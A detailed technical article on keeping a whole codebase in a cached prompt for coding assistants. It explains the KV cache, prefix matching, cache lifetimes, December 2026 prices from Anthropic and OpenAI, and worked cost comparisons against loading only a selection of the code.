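# Keeping a whole codebase in a cached prompt: cost and coding quality

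## How a coding assistant sends code to a model, and what a prompt cache keeps

A coding assistant is a program that sends source code and a request to a large language model, then shows the model's answer or applies its edits to the files. The model keeps nothing between requests, so each prompt, the text sent to the model, must include all the code it needs. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of reading the start of a prompt and charges a small fraction of the normal price for that part when a later prompt starts with the same text. This discount has made it realistic to put an entire codebase before every question, instead of picking out the files that seem relevant. Whether that is a good idea depends on the cost and on how well models work with such long prompts. Caching directly changes only the cost.

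### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

Software cuts text into tokens before a model processes it, and providers bill by the token. A token often covers a few characters of code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of its engineers, defines tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, including both the prompt and the answer, so a codebase that fills the window leaves no room for a reply.

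A coding agent is an assistant that calls a model in a loop. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex sends the model its standing instructions, a list of the tools it can run, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The loop ends when the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call. If the user then asks for a change to the diagram, Codex adds that message to the same history and the loop restarts.

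Every request in this loop carries the full history. Codex does not use OpenAI's parameter for referring back to an earlier response, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who forbid data storage. Bolin concedes that the total amount of data sent therefore grows quadratically as a conversation gets longer.

The arithmetic is short. If the first prompt has S tokens and each call adds g more, call number k sends S + (k − 1)g tokens, and n calls send

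nS + g × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, used a test session that starts at 6,000 tokens and adds 1,300 per call (300 from the model, 1,000 from the tool) for 25 calls. The last prompt in that session is about 37,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent 540,000 tokens by then. At 50 calls the total would be 1.9 million, three and a half times as much for twice the work.

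Loading a whole codebase makes the quadratic part of the formula matter less. In public runs of 2026 models on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, Huang and Liu found a median of 42 calls per session and about 350 new tokens per call. With a 300,000-token codebase at the front of the prompt, 42 such calls send 12.6 million tokens of codebase and only 0.3 million tokens of accumulated history. The total is therefore close to the codebase size times the number of calls.

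Agents that never load a whole codebase also send long prompts. In a dataset of day-to-day use of Codex and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session started at 19,000 tokens, and the median call contained 136,000 tokens.

### What the model computes from a prompt

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, divide a model's work on a request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill is the work that a prompt cache saves, and it goes like this:

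1. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. In each layer, it multiplies every token's vector by three matrices that it learned in training. The products are the token's query, key and value. OpenAI, in its cookbook on prompt caching, describes the query as what a token needs to make sense of itself, the key as what the token represents, and the value as the information it can contribute to others.
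3. The model compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all the tokens before it. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
4. The model adds up the values in proportion to those weights, and uses the sum to update the token's vector. The next layer starts again from the updated vectors.

In OpenAI's example, "she sat by the river bank", the word "river" gets a high weight when the model processes "bank", which shifts the meaning of "bank" toward water and away from money. At the end of prefill, the model has a key and a value for every token at every layer, together called the KV cache.

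Even without prompt caching, the model needs the KV cache while it writes an answer, because it compares each new token's query with all the earlier keys. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the prompt's part of the cache after the answer is finished, instead of discarding it all, so the next request can reuse it.

Caching saves more time on longer prompts. Huang and Liu ran the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on an AMD MI300X accelerator. Prefill for a 21,600-token prompt took about 2 seconds without a stored prefix and about 0.15 seconds with one. In OpenAI's timing tests, the first token of the answer arrived 7% sooner with caching for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts above 150,000 tokens.

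For the 25-call session above, a perfectly working cache lets the model process about 37,000 tokens once each instead of processing 540,000. Bolin describes this as linear rather than quadratic growth. The bill still has a quadratic term, because providers charge a reduced price for every stored token on every call that reuses it.

### Why only an identical prefix matches

In the models discussed here, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding text to the end of a prompt therefore leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged, so an agent that only appends to its history can reuse the keys and values for nearly all of it.

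A change near the start of the prompt invalidates much more of the stored state. Replacing "river" with "savings" in OpenAI's example makes the stored state for "bank" wrong, even though the word "bank" has not changed, because from the second layer on its key and value depend on the words before it. Likewise, if a developer edits a constant in the first file of a prompt, the stored state of every later file is out of date, including files that nobody edited. Inserting a line also moves all later tokens to new positions, which models generally use in the calculation.

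According to *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the documentation for the open-source serving engine vLLM, the engine splits the stored state into blocks and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's own tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. Two blocks with the same code but different text ahead of them get different labels, so the server can't reuse one block's stored state for the other. vLLM reuses only full blocks. In the documentation's example, which uses blocks of four tokens, a request that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one can reuse eight. Commercial providers apply the same principle to the whole start of a prompt, including tool definitions and system instructions, and many small changes can break the match.

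A server that could store each file separately and combine the files in any order would suit code better. Research systems such as CacheBlend attempt this by joining the stored states of text chunks that a model read independently, then recomputing part of the result to recover quality. Kfir and Kfir (2026) explain in *KV-LTM* that, unlike reusing a prefix, this changes which tokens can influence which, or their positions, so the result isn't guaranteed to match that of a fresh reading. They show that restoring the stored state of an unmodified prefix and appending a question is mathematically identical to reading everything again, provided that the tokens, the model weights and the rules on which tokens influence which are the same, and the position numbers are continuous. Servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group requests, so Kfir and Kfir recommend testing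 for equality within a tolerance.

### How large the stored state is, and why it expires

For a standard model, the memory that a prompt cache needs follows from the model's dimensions:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Each layer runs several comparisons in parallel, called heads. The formula counts only key-value heads because, in many models, a group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) applies the formula to Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B, using 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. The result is 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. Llama 3.1 70B has the same dimensions.

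A codebase of 300,000 tokens would thus need a cache of about 98 GB. That figure only illustrates the scale, because Llama 3.1's window ends at 128,000 tokens, where the cache takes 42 GB. An Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 GB of memory. The cache alone would fill it at 244,000 tokens, and the model's weights need another 140 GB. The 300,000 tokens of text take up only 1.3 MB, at the ratio of about 4.5 bytes per token in Kfir and Kfir's storage estimates, so the cache is more than 70,000 times the size of the source files.

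Newer model designs store less. DeepSeek-V2 compresses keys and values into a shorter vector before storing them. *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B keeps a full set of keys and values in only 16 of its 64 layers, while the other 48 hold a state that stays the same size however long the prompt is.

| Model | Bytes per token | Cache for 300,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 39 GB |
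| Llama 3 70B | 327,680 | 98 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516,096 | 155 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 | 21 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 20 GB, plus the fixed-size state |

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the dimensions of their commercial models, so outsiders can't do this calculation for them. But even a 20 GB cache for one customer's codebase takes up a quarter of an H100's memory, and the server has to hold it while the customer reads the last answer and types the next question.

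Caches expire because the server has limited memory for stored state. In Huang and Liu's main setup, the server had room for 400,000 tokens, enough for about 18 agent sessions of average length. A single 300,000-token codebase would take up three quarters of that space. When space runs out, vLLM discards the blocks that have gone unused the longest. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of serving coding agents, concludes that several long sessions on one server are likely to outgrow the accelerator's memory. The ideal policy in that case would discard the session whose next request is furthest in the future, but a server can only estimate when requests will arrive.

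On a self-hosted server, a short burst of traffic can cause cache misses that continue long after the burst ends. Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of identical workloads and gave one of each pair five minutes of extra traffic. In 9 pairs, only the server with the extra traffic got stuck, reading about 10% of its input tokens from the cache for the rest of the 90-minute run, compared with 95% for the other server. Sessions kept pushing each other's state out of memory before their next call, which made each call take longer, so more sessions piled up.

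Commercial providers instead offer a minimum lifetime. Anthropic keeps a stored prefix in memory for at least 5 minutes or, at a higher price, 1 hour. OpenAI offers minimums of 30 minutes or 12 hours for its current models. It may move the data to storage on the same machine when the accelerator's memory is full. A request within OpenAI's minimum qualifies for the lower rate, but OpenAI does not guarantee that its servers reuse the stored state or respond faster.

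A long pause is expensive for anyone with a very long prompt. InfoQ (2026) cites Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who gave the extreme case of a user with 900,000 tokens in a session who steps away for an hour. By then the cache no longer holds the session, so the user's next message, however short, makes the model process the whole history again, which uses a significant share of the user's allowance.

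### The 2024 launches

Anthropic released prompt caching as a public beta on 14 August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic speeds up its AI model access times with prompt caching* (2024). Storing a prefix cost 25% more than normal input, and reusing it cost 10% of the normal price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024) gives the example of a conversation about a 100,000-token book, where caching cut the wait for the first token from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds and the cost by 90%. The stored prefix expired after five minutes without use. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024), in *Prompt caching with Claude*, pointed out that an application that sends a prompt less than once every five minutes loses money, because it pays the storage surcharge and never gets the discount. He also noted that Google's Gemini already had a similar feature.

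OpenAI followed on 1 October with a smaller discount of 50%, described in *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024). The discount applied automatically to prompts longer than 1,024 tokens, and storing a prefix cost nothing extra. The company's first example of repeated context was a developer editing a codebase. Both companies have since cut the price of reused tokens to a tenth of the normal input price or less on their current models, and OpenAI now charges for storage too.

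### Three ways to supply the code

The simplest way to give a model code is to join all the files of a codebase into one long text and place it at the start of the prompt, before the question. The model then has all the code from the first call, but the user pays for the whole text on every call.

A program can also send excerpts of the code. In retrieval, an index or ranking method chooses pieces that seem related to the question, and the program puts only those in the prompt. In agent search, the model finds code through tool calls that list directories, search for names and open files, as Codex does with its shell. The code it opens is added to the end of the history and becomes part of the prefix for the next call, so agent search also makes heavy use of the cache. Files the model never opens add nothing to the cost, but they can't inform the answer either.

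The remaining option is a summary, which is much shorter than the code and describes what the modules do and how they fit together. It is cheap enough to keep in every prompt, but it does not contain the exact lines that need changing, so people combine it with search.

Anthropic suggests that coding assistants keep less than the whole codebase in a cached prompt. Its 2024 launch post mentioned a summarized version, and its current guide, *Prompt caching*, widens this to "relevant sections or a summarized version". The same list of uses recommends embedding entire books and papers, so Anthropic does not object to very long prompts in general. It gives no reason for treating code differently, and when it first gave this advice its models had a window of 200,000 tokens, too small for many codebases. The advice is a reason to test summaries and selected sections before loading the whole codebase,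 but it does not prove that they work better.

### Where an effect on quality can come from

Anthropic's guide says that a response with caching is identical to the one a user would get without it. OpenAI says that caching does not change how the model generates its output, but that two identical requests may get different answers with or without a cache. Kfir and Kfir's derivation supports the view that caching does not affect generation, since the cached keys and values for an unmodified prefix match those the model would compute by processing the prefix again, up to rounding.

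One way caching can affect code quality is by making prompts longer. The discount leads people to send longer prompts than they would otherwise pay for, and a model may write better or worse code with 300,000 tokens in its prompt than with 20,000.

Protecting the cache can also change what the prompt contains. When a user changes the working directory in the middle of a session, Codex leaves the original description in place and appends a message with the new one, because correcting the description near the top would force the model to reprocess everything after it. The prompt then contains both directories. This is probably harmless, but a developer would write the prompt differently if reprocessing were free.

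Deleting a model's old reasoning did harm in Claude Code. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed how the program resumed sessions after a pause of more than an hour. These sessions had already lost their cache, so the program was meant to drop the old reasoning once, making the prompt shorter and cheaper to process again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made the program drop reasoning on every later turn too, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also changed the prefix each time, so requests missed the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

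## Measuring the codebase and working out the cost of keeping it cached

Keeping a codebase cached costs roughly its size in tokens, times the number of requests, times the cache-read price per token, plus a one-time charge for storing it. Size is the easiest of these to get wrong, because most repositories contain a lot of text that developers wouldn't want a model to read.

### Counting the tokens

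A developer can get a first estimate of the token count by dividing the total bytes in the source files by four. Kfir and Kfir's storage estimates assume about 4.5 bytes per token, but code has more punctuation and unusual names than prose, so a lower divisor is safer. At four bytes per token, a megabyte of source is about 250,000 tokens.

To get a more accurate count, the developer has to use the tokenizer of the model that will read the code, because models split the same file into different numbers of tokens. OpenAI's open-source tokenizer library, tiktoken, runs on the developer's own machine. Anthropic has an endpoint that returns a request's token count without generating an answer.

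The bill depends on the token counts in the provider's response. Anthropic lets a developer send a request with the output limit set to zero, so that the model reads the prompt, the server caches it, and the response contains only the usage figures. Total input is the sum of three fields, which count the tokens read from the cache, the tokens written to it, and the tokens after the last cached part. The third field is misleadingly named `input_tokens`. With a 200,000-token document in the cache and a 50-token question, it shows 50.

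What to leave out matters more than which tokenizer to use. Good candidates are:

- installed dependencies and vendored copies of other projects
- lock files, which consist largely of version numbers and hashes and take many tokens per line
- generated code, minified bundles and build output
- test fixtures, recorded responses, translation tables and other data

A 2 MB fixture file included by mistake adds about 500,000 tokens. At the prices below, keeping it in the prompt for 40 requests on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $6.40, more than the code in the worked example.

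Repomix, an open-source command-line tool, combines a repository's files into one text, with a directory tree at the top and a label before each file. It skips files excluded by the project's `.gitignore` or by a built-in list of patterns, such as dependency folders. It also prints token counts for the whole text and for the largest files. The counts for the largest files are worth reading first because they show what else to exclude. Repomix counts with an OpenAI tokenizer by default, so its total for a Claude or Gemini model is only an estimate.

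### What fits in a window of about a million tokens

OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's top model in November 2026, has the same limits.

The code can't take up all 922,000 tokens either, because an agent also needs room for test output, diffs and its own reasoning. The median Codex or Claude Code call contains 136,000 tokens, but some of those are source files that the agent found by searching, which a preloaded codebase would already include. Setting aside about 170,000 tokens for instructions and history leaves about 750,000 for code. An agent that uses up that space has to delete or summarize part of its history.

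The number of tokens per line depends on the language and line length. When Anthropic introduced its million-token window in 2025, it said the window would hold more than 75,000 lines, or about 13 tokens per line. Google's guide to long prompts equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of 80 characters, or 20 tokens per line. Most lines of code are shorter than 80 characters, so 10 to 13 tokens per line is a reasonable guess for ordinary code, and 20 is a cautious upper estimate.

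| Lines of code | Tokens at 10 per line | Tokens at 20 per line | Within 750,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | yes |
| 30,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | yes |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | only with short lines |
| 75,000 | 750,000 | 1,500,000 | barely, with short lines |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | no |

So small and medium projects can be loaded whole, as can one service within a larger repository. Loading everything may still be a poor choice, since models do not use every part of a very long prompt equally well.

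### Prices in December 2026

The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's price list. The GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna prices come from OpenAI's October 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, except the 12-hour write prices, which are calculated from the multiplier in OpenAI's caching guide. GPT-6.2 Astra's input, read and output prices are those Willison (2026) recorded at its launch on 17 November in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

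| Model and prompt length | Input | Write, shorter lifetime | Write, longer lifetime | Read | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 16.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, over 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.50 |
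| GPT-6.2 Astra, up to 272,000 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, over 272,000 | 16.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 | 0.80 | 60.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, short context | 2.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, long context | 4.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 15.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna, short context | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna, long context | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

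The shorter and longer cache lifetimes are 5 minutes and 1 hour for Claude, and 30 minutes and 12 hours for the OpenAI models.

Three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model in the table charge more for long prompts. According to OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra, once a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, the full request costs twice as much for input and cache and 1.5 times as much for output. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, gives the same rule for the newer model, along with its write prices. Haiku 5.5 gets five times more expensive above 100,000 tokens. Anthropic lists no higher rate for long prompts on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

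Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same cache read price, but Fable costs twice as much for everything else. Someone who loads a large codebase once and then asks many short questions pays nearly the same for either model.

Some customers also pay a multiplier on the whole bill. According to TrustList, OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-6.2 Astra costs twice the standard price and batch processing costs half. Batch processing doesn't suit an agent loop, because each request has to wait for the answer to the previous one. OpenAI also adds 10% for processing data in a chosen region on models released since 5 March 2026.

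Other providers have priced caching differently. In 2025, Google charged $4.50 per million tokens per hour to store an explicit cache for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on top of the read price. Storing 300,000 tokens for an hour cost $1.35, while sending them again without a cache cost $0.75, so keeping an idle cache for an hour lost money. In late 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for new input and $0.028 for cached input, with no fee for cache writes or storage. Its window was then 128,000 tokens, too small for the codebase in the example below.

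### When caching pays for itself

Let w be the cost of writing the codebase to the cache and r the cost of reading it back, both as multiples of the cost of sending it once at the ordinary input price. For Opus 5.5 with a 5-minute cache lifetime, w = 5/4 = 1.25 and r = 0.20/4 = 0.05.

Without caching, N requests cost N. With caching, the first request writes the prefix and the other N − 1 read it, so together they cost w + (N − 1)r. Caching is cheaper when

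w + (N − 1)r < N

Moving the terms in N to one side gives w − r < N(1 − r), and so

N > (w − r)/(1 − r)

For Opus 5.5 with the 5-minute lifetime, the right-hand side is 1.2/0.95 = 1.26, so caching saves money from the second request. With the 1-hour lifetime, w is 2 and the right-hand side is 2.05. Two requests then cost 2.05 with caching and 2 without, so caching saves money from the third request.

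| Price scheme | w | r | Caching pays from | Cost of 10 requests | Cost of 40 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.2, 5 minutes | 1.25 | 0.025 | request 2 | 1.48 | 2.23 |
| Opus 5.5, 5 minutes; GPT-6.2 Astra, 30 minutes | 1.25 | 0.05 | request 2 | 1.70 | 3.20 |
| Opus 5.5, 1 hour | 2 | 0.05 | request 3 | 2.45 | 3.95 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 hours | 2.5 | 0.05 | request 3 | 2.95 | 4.45 |
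| GPT-6 Luna, 30 minutes | 1.25 | 0.1 | request 2 | 2.15 | 5.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 12 hours | 2.5 | 0.1 | request 3 | 3.40 | 6.40 |

The last two columns give costs as multiples of the cost of one uncached reading, so without caching they would be 10 and 40. A long-prompt surcharge doesn't change the threshold, because it doubles the input, cache-write and cache-read prices alike.

The formula assumes that every request after the first finds the prefix in the cache. If only a share h of requests find it there and the rest write it again, the average request costs hr + (1 − h)w. That is less than 1 when h is above (w − 1)/(w − r), which for Opus 5.5 is 21% with the 5-minute lifetime and 51% with the 1-hour one. In almost any working session, h is above 21%.

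Anthropic's caches belong to a workspace within a customer's organization, so colleagues in that workspace who send an identical prefix share one write, and their requests all count toward N. Requests that start at the same moment don't share a write, because a cache entry becomes available only after the first response begins. Starting five agents together on a 300,000-token codebase with Opus 5.5 costs $7.50, because each agent writes the cache for $1.50. If four of them wait for the first response to begin, the total is $1.74.

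Caching a codebase costs extra if a developer asks only one question about it. OpenAI's current models cache prompts by default, and *GPT-6 Astra Pro*, a model page on the reseller OpenRouter, warns that cache writes are billed even if the prefix is never read again. For one 300,000-token question to GPT-6.2 Astra, the write costs $6.00, while uncached input would cost $4.80. To avoid the extra $1.20, a developer can set the caching mode to "explicit" and mark no breakpoints. Anthropic caches a prefix only when the developer requests it.

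### Forty requests about 300,000 tokens of code

Suppose a codebase has 300,000 tokens, about 30,000 lines at 10 tokens each, and an agent makes 40 requests to Opus 5.5 without a pause longer than five minutes. Suppose too that the cached copy of the code stays as it was at the start, with the agent's edits appearing only in the history; changing the cached files themselves would add further writes. The code costs:

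- 300,000 tokens written at $5 per million: $1.50
- 39 reads of 300,000 tokens at $0.20 per million, or $0.06 each: $2.34

Caching the whole codebase costs $3.84 over 40 requests. Without caching, the code would cost $1.20 per request, or $48 in total. Caching only a selection of 20,000 tokens would cost about $0.26, with $0.10 for the write and $0.156 for the 39 reads.

Caching makes the whole codebase about 12 times cheaper, but it makes the selection cheaper by the same factor, so the whole codebase still costs 15 times as much. People who justify a very long prompt by its discount are usually comparing it with the uncached cost of $48, but the relevant comparison is with the $0.26 that the cached selection costs.

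The code is only part of the bill, though. For the rest, take Huang and Liu's test session again, which starts at 6,000 tokens and grows by g = 1,300 per call, of which the model writes 300. If the agent caches its history as it goes, N requests write g(N − 1) tokens of history and read back

g × (N − 1)(N − 2)/2

With N = 40, the agent writes 50,700 tokens to the cache and reads 963,300 from it. The model's output is billed twice, first at the output price and then as a cache write when it is included in the next prompt.

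| Part of the bill, 40 requests on Opus 5.5 | Whole codebase, cached | 20,000-token selection, cached | Whole codebase, no caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | $3.84 | $0.26 | $48.00 |
| Instructions and history | $0.52 | $0.52 | $5.02 |
| Output | $0.24 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Total | $4.60 | $1.02 | $53.26 |

The gap between the whole codebase and the selection falls from 15 times to about 4.5 times, and it narrows further if the model writes more. Output on Opus 5.5 costs 100 times as much per token as a cache read, so reading the 300,000-token codebase from the cache once costs the same as 3,000 tokens of output. A model that reasons at length can easily produce that much in one call. With 2,000 output tokens per call instead of 300, the whole codebase costs $6.55 in total and the selection costs $2.96.

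The difference is $3.58 per session in the first case and $3.59 in the second, since only the code differs. A developer who runs five sessions a day, 20 days a month, would pay about $360 more per month to keep everything in the prompt. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the extra code improves the answers, which can't be determined from prices alone.

This comparison gives both sessions 40 calls, but an agent that starts with a selection may need more, because it has to look for whatever the selection lacks. At the same 1,300 tokens per call, the session that starts from 20,000 tokens could run for about 130 calls before it cost as much as 40 calls with the whole codebase. Caching the whole codebase would therefore be cheaper only if it saved the agent about 90 calls per session.

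### Pauses and the choice of lifetime

Suppose the developer takes a fifteen-minute break after the twentieth request, and the 5-minute cache expires. Request 21 then writes the 300,000 tokens of code to the cache again for $1.50 instead of reading them for $0.06, along with about 30,700 tokens of instructions and history. The break adds $1.59, raising the cost of the session from $4.60 to $6.19.

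The cache can expire even during active work. Anthropic measures its lifetime from the start of a request, so the time spent generating a response counts against it. With a 5-minute lifetime, if a response takes four minutes, the next request has to start within about one minute. An agent that waits six minutes for a test suite will miss the 5-minute cache every time it runs the tests.

The 1-hour lifetime costs $8 per million tokens to write instead of $5. For the 300,000 tokens of code that is an extra $0.90, and each expiry that it prevents saves $1.44. One pause of between five minutes and an hour is therefore enough to justify it. A pause of more than an hour, such as a night, expires both caches, and then the 1-hour cache is the more expensive one to rewrite. In general, if a session has a pauses that outlast 5 minutes, and b of those also outlast an hour, the longer lifetime is cheaper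 when

1.2a > 0.75 + 1.95b

As before, the numbers are multiples of the cost of one uncached reading. An expiry costs 1.2 with the short lifetime and 1.95 with the long one, and the first long-lifetime write costs an extra 0.75.

A program can also keep the 5-minute cache from expiring while the developer is away by sending a request with the output limit set to zero every four and a half minutes. Each read restarts the five minutes at no extra charge. Each request costs $0.06 for the code, so the six needed to cover a half-hour pause cost $0.36, which is less than either rewriting the cache or paying the surcharge for the 1-hour lifetime. The table compares the options for the code alone, over 40 requests with different numbers of half-hour pauses.

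| Half-hour pauses | 5-minute cache | 5-minute cache, kept alive | 1-hour cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $3.84 | $3.84 | $4.74 |
| 1 | $5.28 | $4.20 | $4.74 |
| 2 | $6.72 | $4.56 | $4.74 |
| 3 | $8.16 | $4.92 | $4.74 |

Keeping the cache alive with regular requests is cheap here only because cache reads on Opus 5.5 cost a twentieth of the input price. It also takes extra software, and the keep-alive requests must use the same reasoning settings as the real ones, or they will refresh the wrong prefix. Anthropic recommends the 1-hour cache lifetime for longer gaps between requests, and that option is simpler for one developer with an unpredictable schedule.

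A prompt can use both lifetimes, as long as the longer one comes first. This suits a codebase well, because the code can have the 1-hour lifetime and the much smaller session history can have the 5-minute one. In the session with the coffee break, this costs $5.65, compared with $6.19 when everything has the 5-minute lifetime. Anthropic also doesn't count cache reads against a customer's rate limit, which helps heavy users.

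OpenAI's default lifetime is 30 minutes at the same write multiplier, 1.25, so the coffee break would add no cost there. The 12-hour option has a multiplier of 2.5. The extra 1.25 is slightly more than the 1.2 that one expiry costs on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the option has to prevent two expiries to pay for itself. A normal day with a lunch break and a long meeting has that many. The 12 hours run from the write, and reading the prefix does not restart them, so a developer who loads the code at 9 a.m. has it cached until 9 p.m. and pays for a new write the next day. Changing from 30 minutes to 12 hours partway through costs a full new write.

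### The same job with a long-prompt surcharge

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same list prices for input and output, $8 and $40. At 300,000 tokens the codebase is over OpenAI's threshold of 272,000, and the same uninterrupted 40-request session costs very different amounts on the two models:

- On Fable 5.2, the code costs $5.34 and the whole session $6.63.
- On GPT-6.2 Astra, the code costs $15.36 and the whole session $18.17.

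Without the surcharge, the session would cost $9.21 on Astra. The rest of the difference comes from Astra's read price, which is twice Fable's even for short prompts.

Because the surcharge applies to the entire request, a small cut in the code can greatly reduce the cost. The prompt in this session includes 6,000 tokens of instructions and grows by about 51,000 tokens between the first request and the last. Cutting the codebase by 30%, to 210,000 tokens, would keep every request under the threshold and reduce the cost of the session by 62%, to $6.90. For a project slightly over the threshold, excluding a directory of old tests may save more than any choice of cache lifetime.

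A session can also pass the 272,000-token threshold partway through. With 250,000 tokens of code, this happens on the fourteenth request. The cost of reading the cached prefix then rises from $0.11 to $0.22, and every later request is billed at the higher rate.

The next table gives the cost of the code alone for 40 uninterrupted requests, using the shorter cache lifetime. For all the OpenAI models, the costs of the 300,000-token prompt use the long-context rate.

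| Model | 300,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5.34 | $0.36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3.84 | $0.26 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.92 | $0.13 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.77 | $0.01 | 75 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $15.36 | $0.51 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $3.84 | $0.13 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.31 | $0.01 | 30 |

Without a surcharge, the ratio is 300,000 divided by 20,000, or 15. OpenAI's surcharge doubles it, and Haiku's multiplies it by five. Reading the whole codebase 40 times with GPT-6 Luna still costs only 31 cents, so with the cheapest models, cost is little reason to avoid a long prompt.

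These figures will go out of date quickly, and the read price matters most. On the older GPT-6 Astra, which charged $1 per million tokens for reads and $10 for input before the surcharge, the same job would cost $30.90. GPT-6.2 Astra's input price is only 20% lower, but its read price is 60% lower, and the job costs half as much.

Subscribers may not have to pay any of these costs. OpenAI's help page on usage charges says that long prompts can lead to additional charges, except for people who use Codex while signed in with a ChatGPT account.

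## Arranging the prompt so that the cache keeps matching

The costs above apply only if the code at the front of the prompt stays identical from one request to the next. This is difficult with a coding assistant, because its tools and settings and the code all change as it works.

### The order of the prompt

Changing any part of a prompt means paying to process everything after it again, so the material that changes least should go first:

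1. Tool definitions. Anthropic and OpenAI both place these ahead of anything else the developer supplies.
2. Standing instructions, such as coding conventions.
3. The code, starting with the files that change least.
4. The session history, in the order it happened.
5. The current request, along with anything that differs each time, such as the date or the name of the file open in the editor.

On Anthropic's API, cached code is less likely to be invalidated if it is in the system prompt, the part reserved for standing instructions, than in the first user message. Anthropic caches tools, the system prompt and messages as successive levels. Adding an image, or changing the `tool_choice` setting that controls whether the model must use a tool, invalidates the cached messages but not the cached system prompt.

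With OpenAI's models, the code should go in a developer message at the start of the input rather than in the top-level `instructions` field. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI adds that field after the rest of the input and charges the full input price for it on every request. On GPT-6.2 Astra, a 300,000-token codebase in that field would cost $4.80 per request. Over 40 requests that comes to $192, compared with $15.36 when the codebase is cached.

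### Breakpoints on Anthropic's interface

Anthropic's servers store a prefix only where a breakpoint marks its end. A developer sets a breakpoint by adding a `cache_control` field to a block, which is one unit of the request, such as a tool definition, a passage of text or a tool result. Each breakpoint creates one cache entry, covering everything from the start of the prompt through that block.

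On the next request, the server checks for a matching entry at the new breakpoint. If there is none, it steps back one block at a time, checking up to 20 positions including the breakpoint. Even unchanged text can match only at a position where an earlier request wrote an entry.

Anthropic also offers an automatic mode, which places the breakpoint on the last block that can be cached. This works well within one session, because each request extends the previous one. It works badly for a developer who opens a new session for each question about the same codebase. The last block is then the question, and every stored entry ends with a different question, so the server finds nothing to reuse. On Opus 5.5, writing the same 300,000 tokens to the cache then costs $1.50 per session. With an explicit breakpoint on the last block of code, later sessions can read those tokens for $0.06.

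The 20-position limit can also cause misses within a session. In Anthropic's example, one request ends at block 15 and the next ends at block 35. The server checks blocks 35 to 16 and stops one block short of the stored entry. Consecutive tool calls count as one position, as do consecutive tool results, so parallel calls alone rarely cause this. If there is a separate breakpoint after the code, the server searches back from that one too, so it still finds the cached code and only the history has to be written to the cache again.

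A request can have up to four breakpoints, which are themselves free. For a codebase, a sensible arrangement is to put one after the instructions, one after the files that rarely change, one after the files that often change, and one on the latest message.

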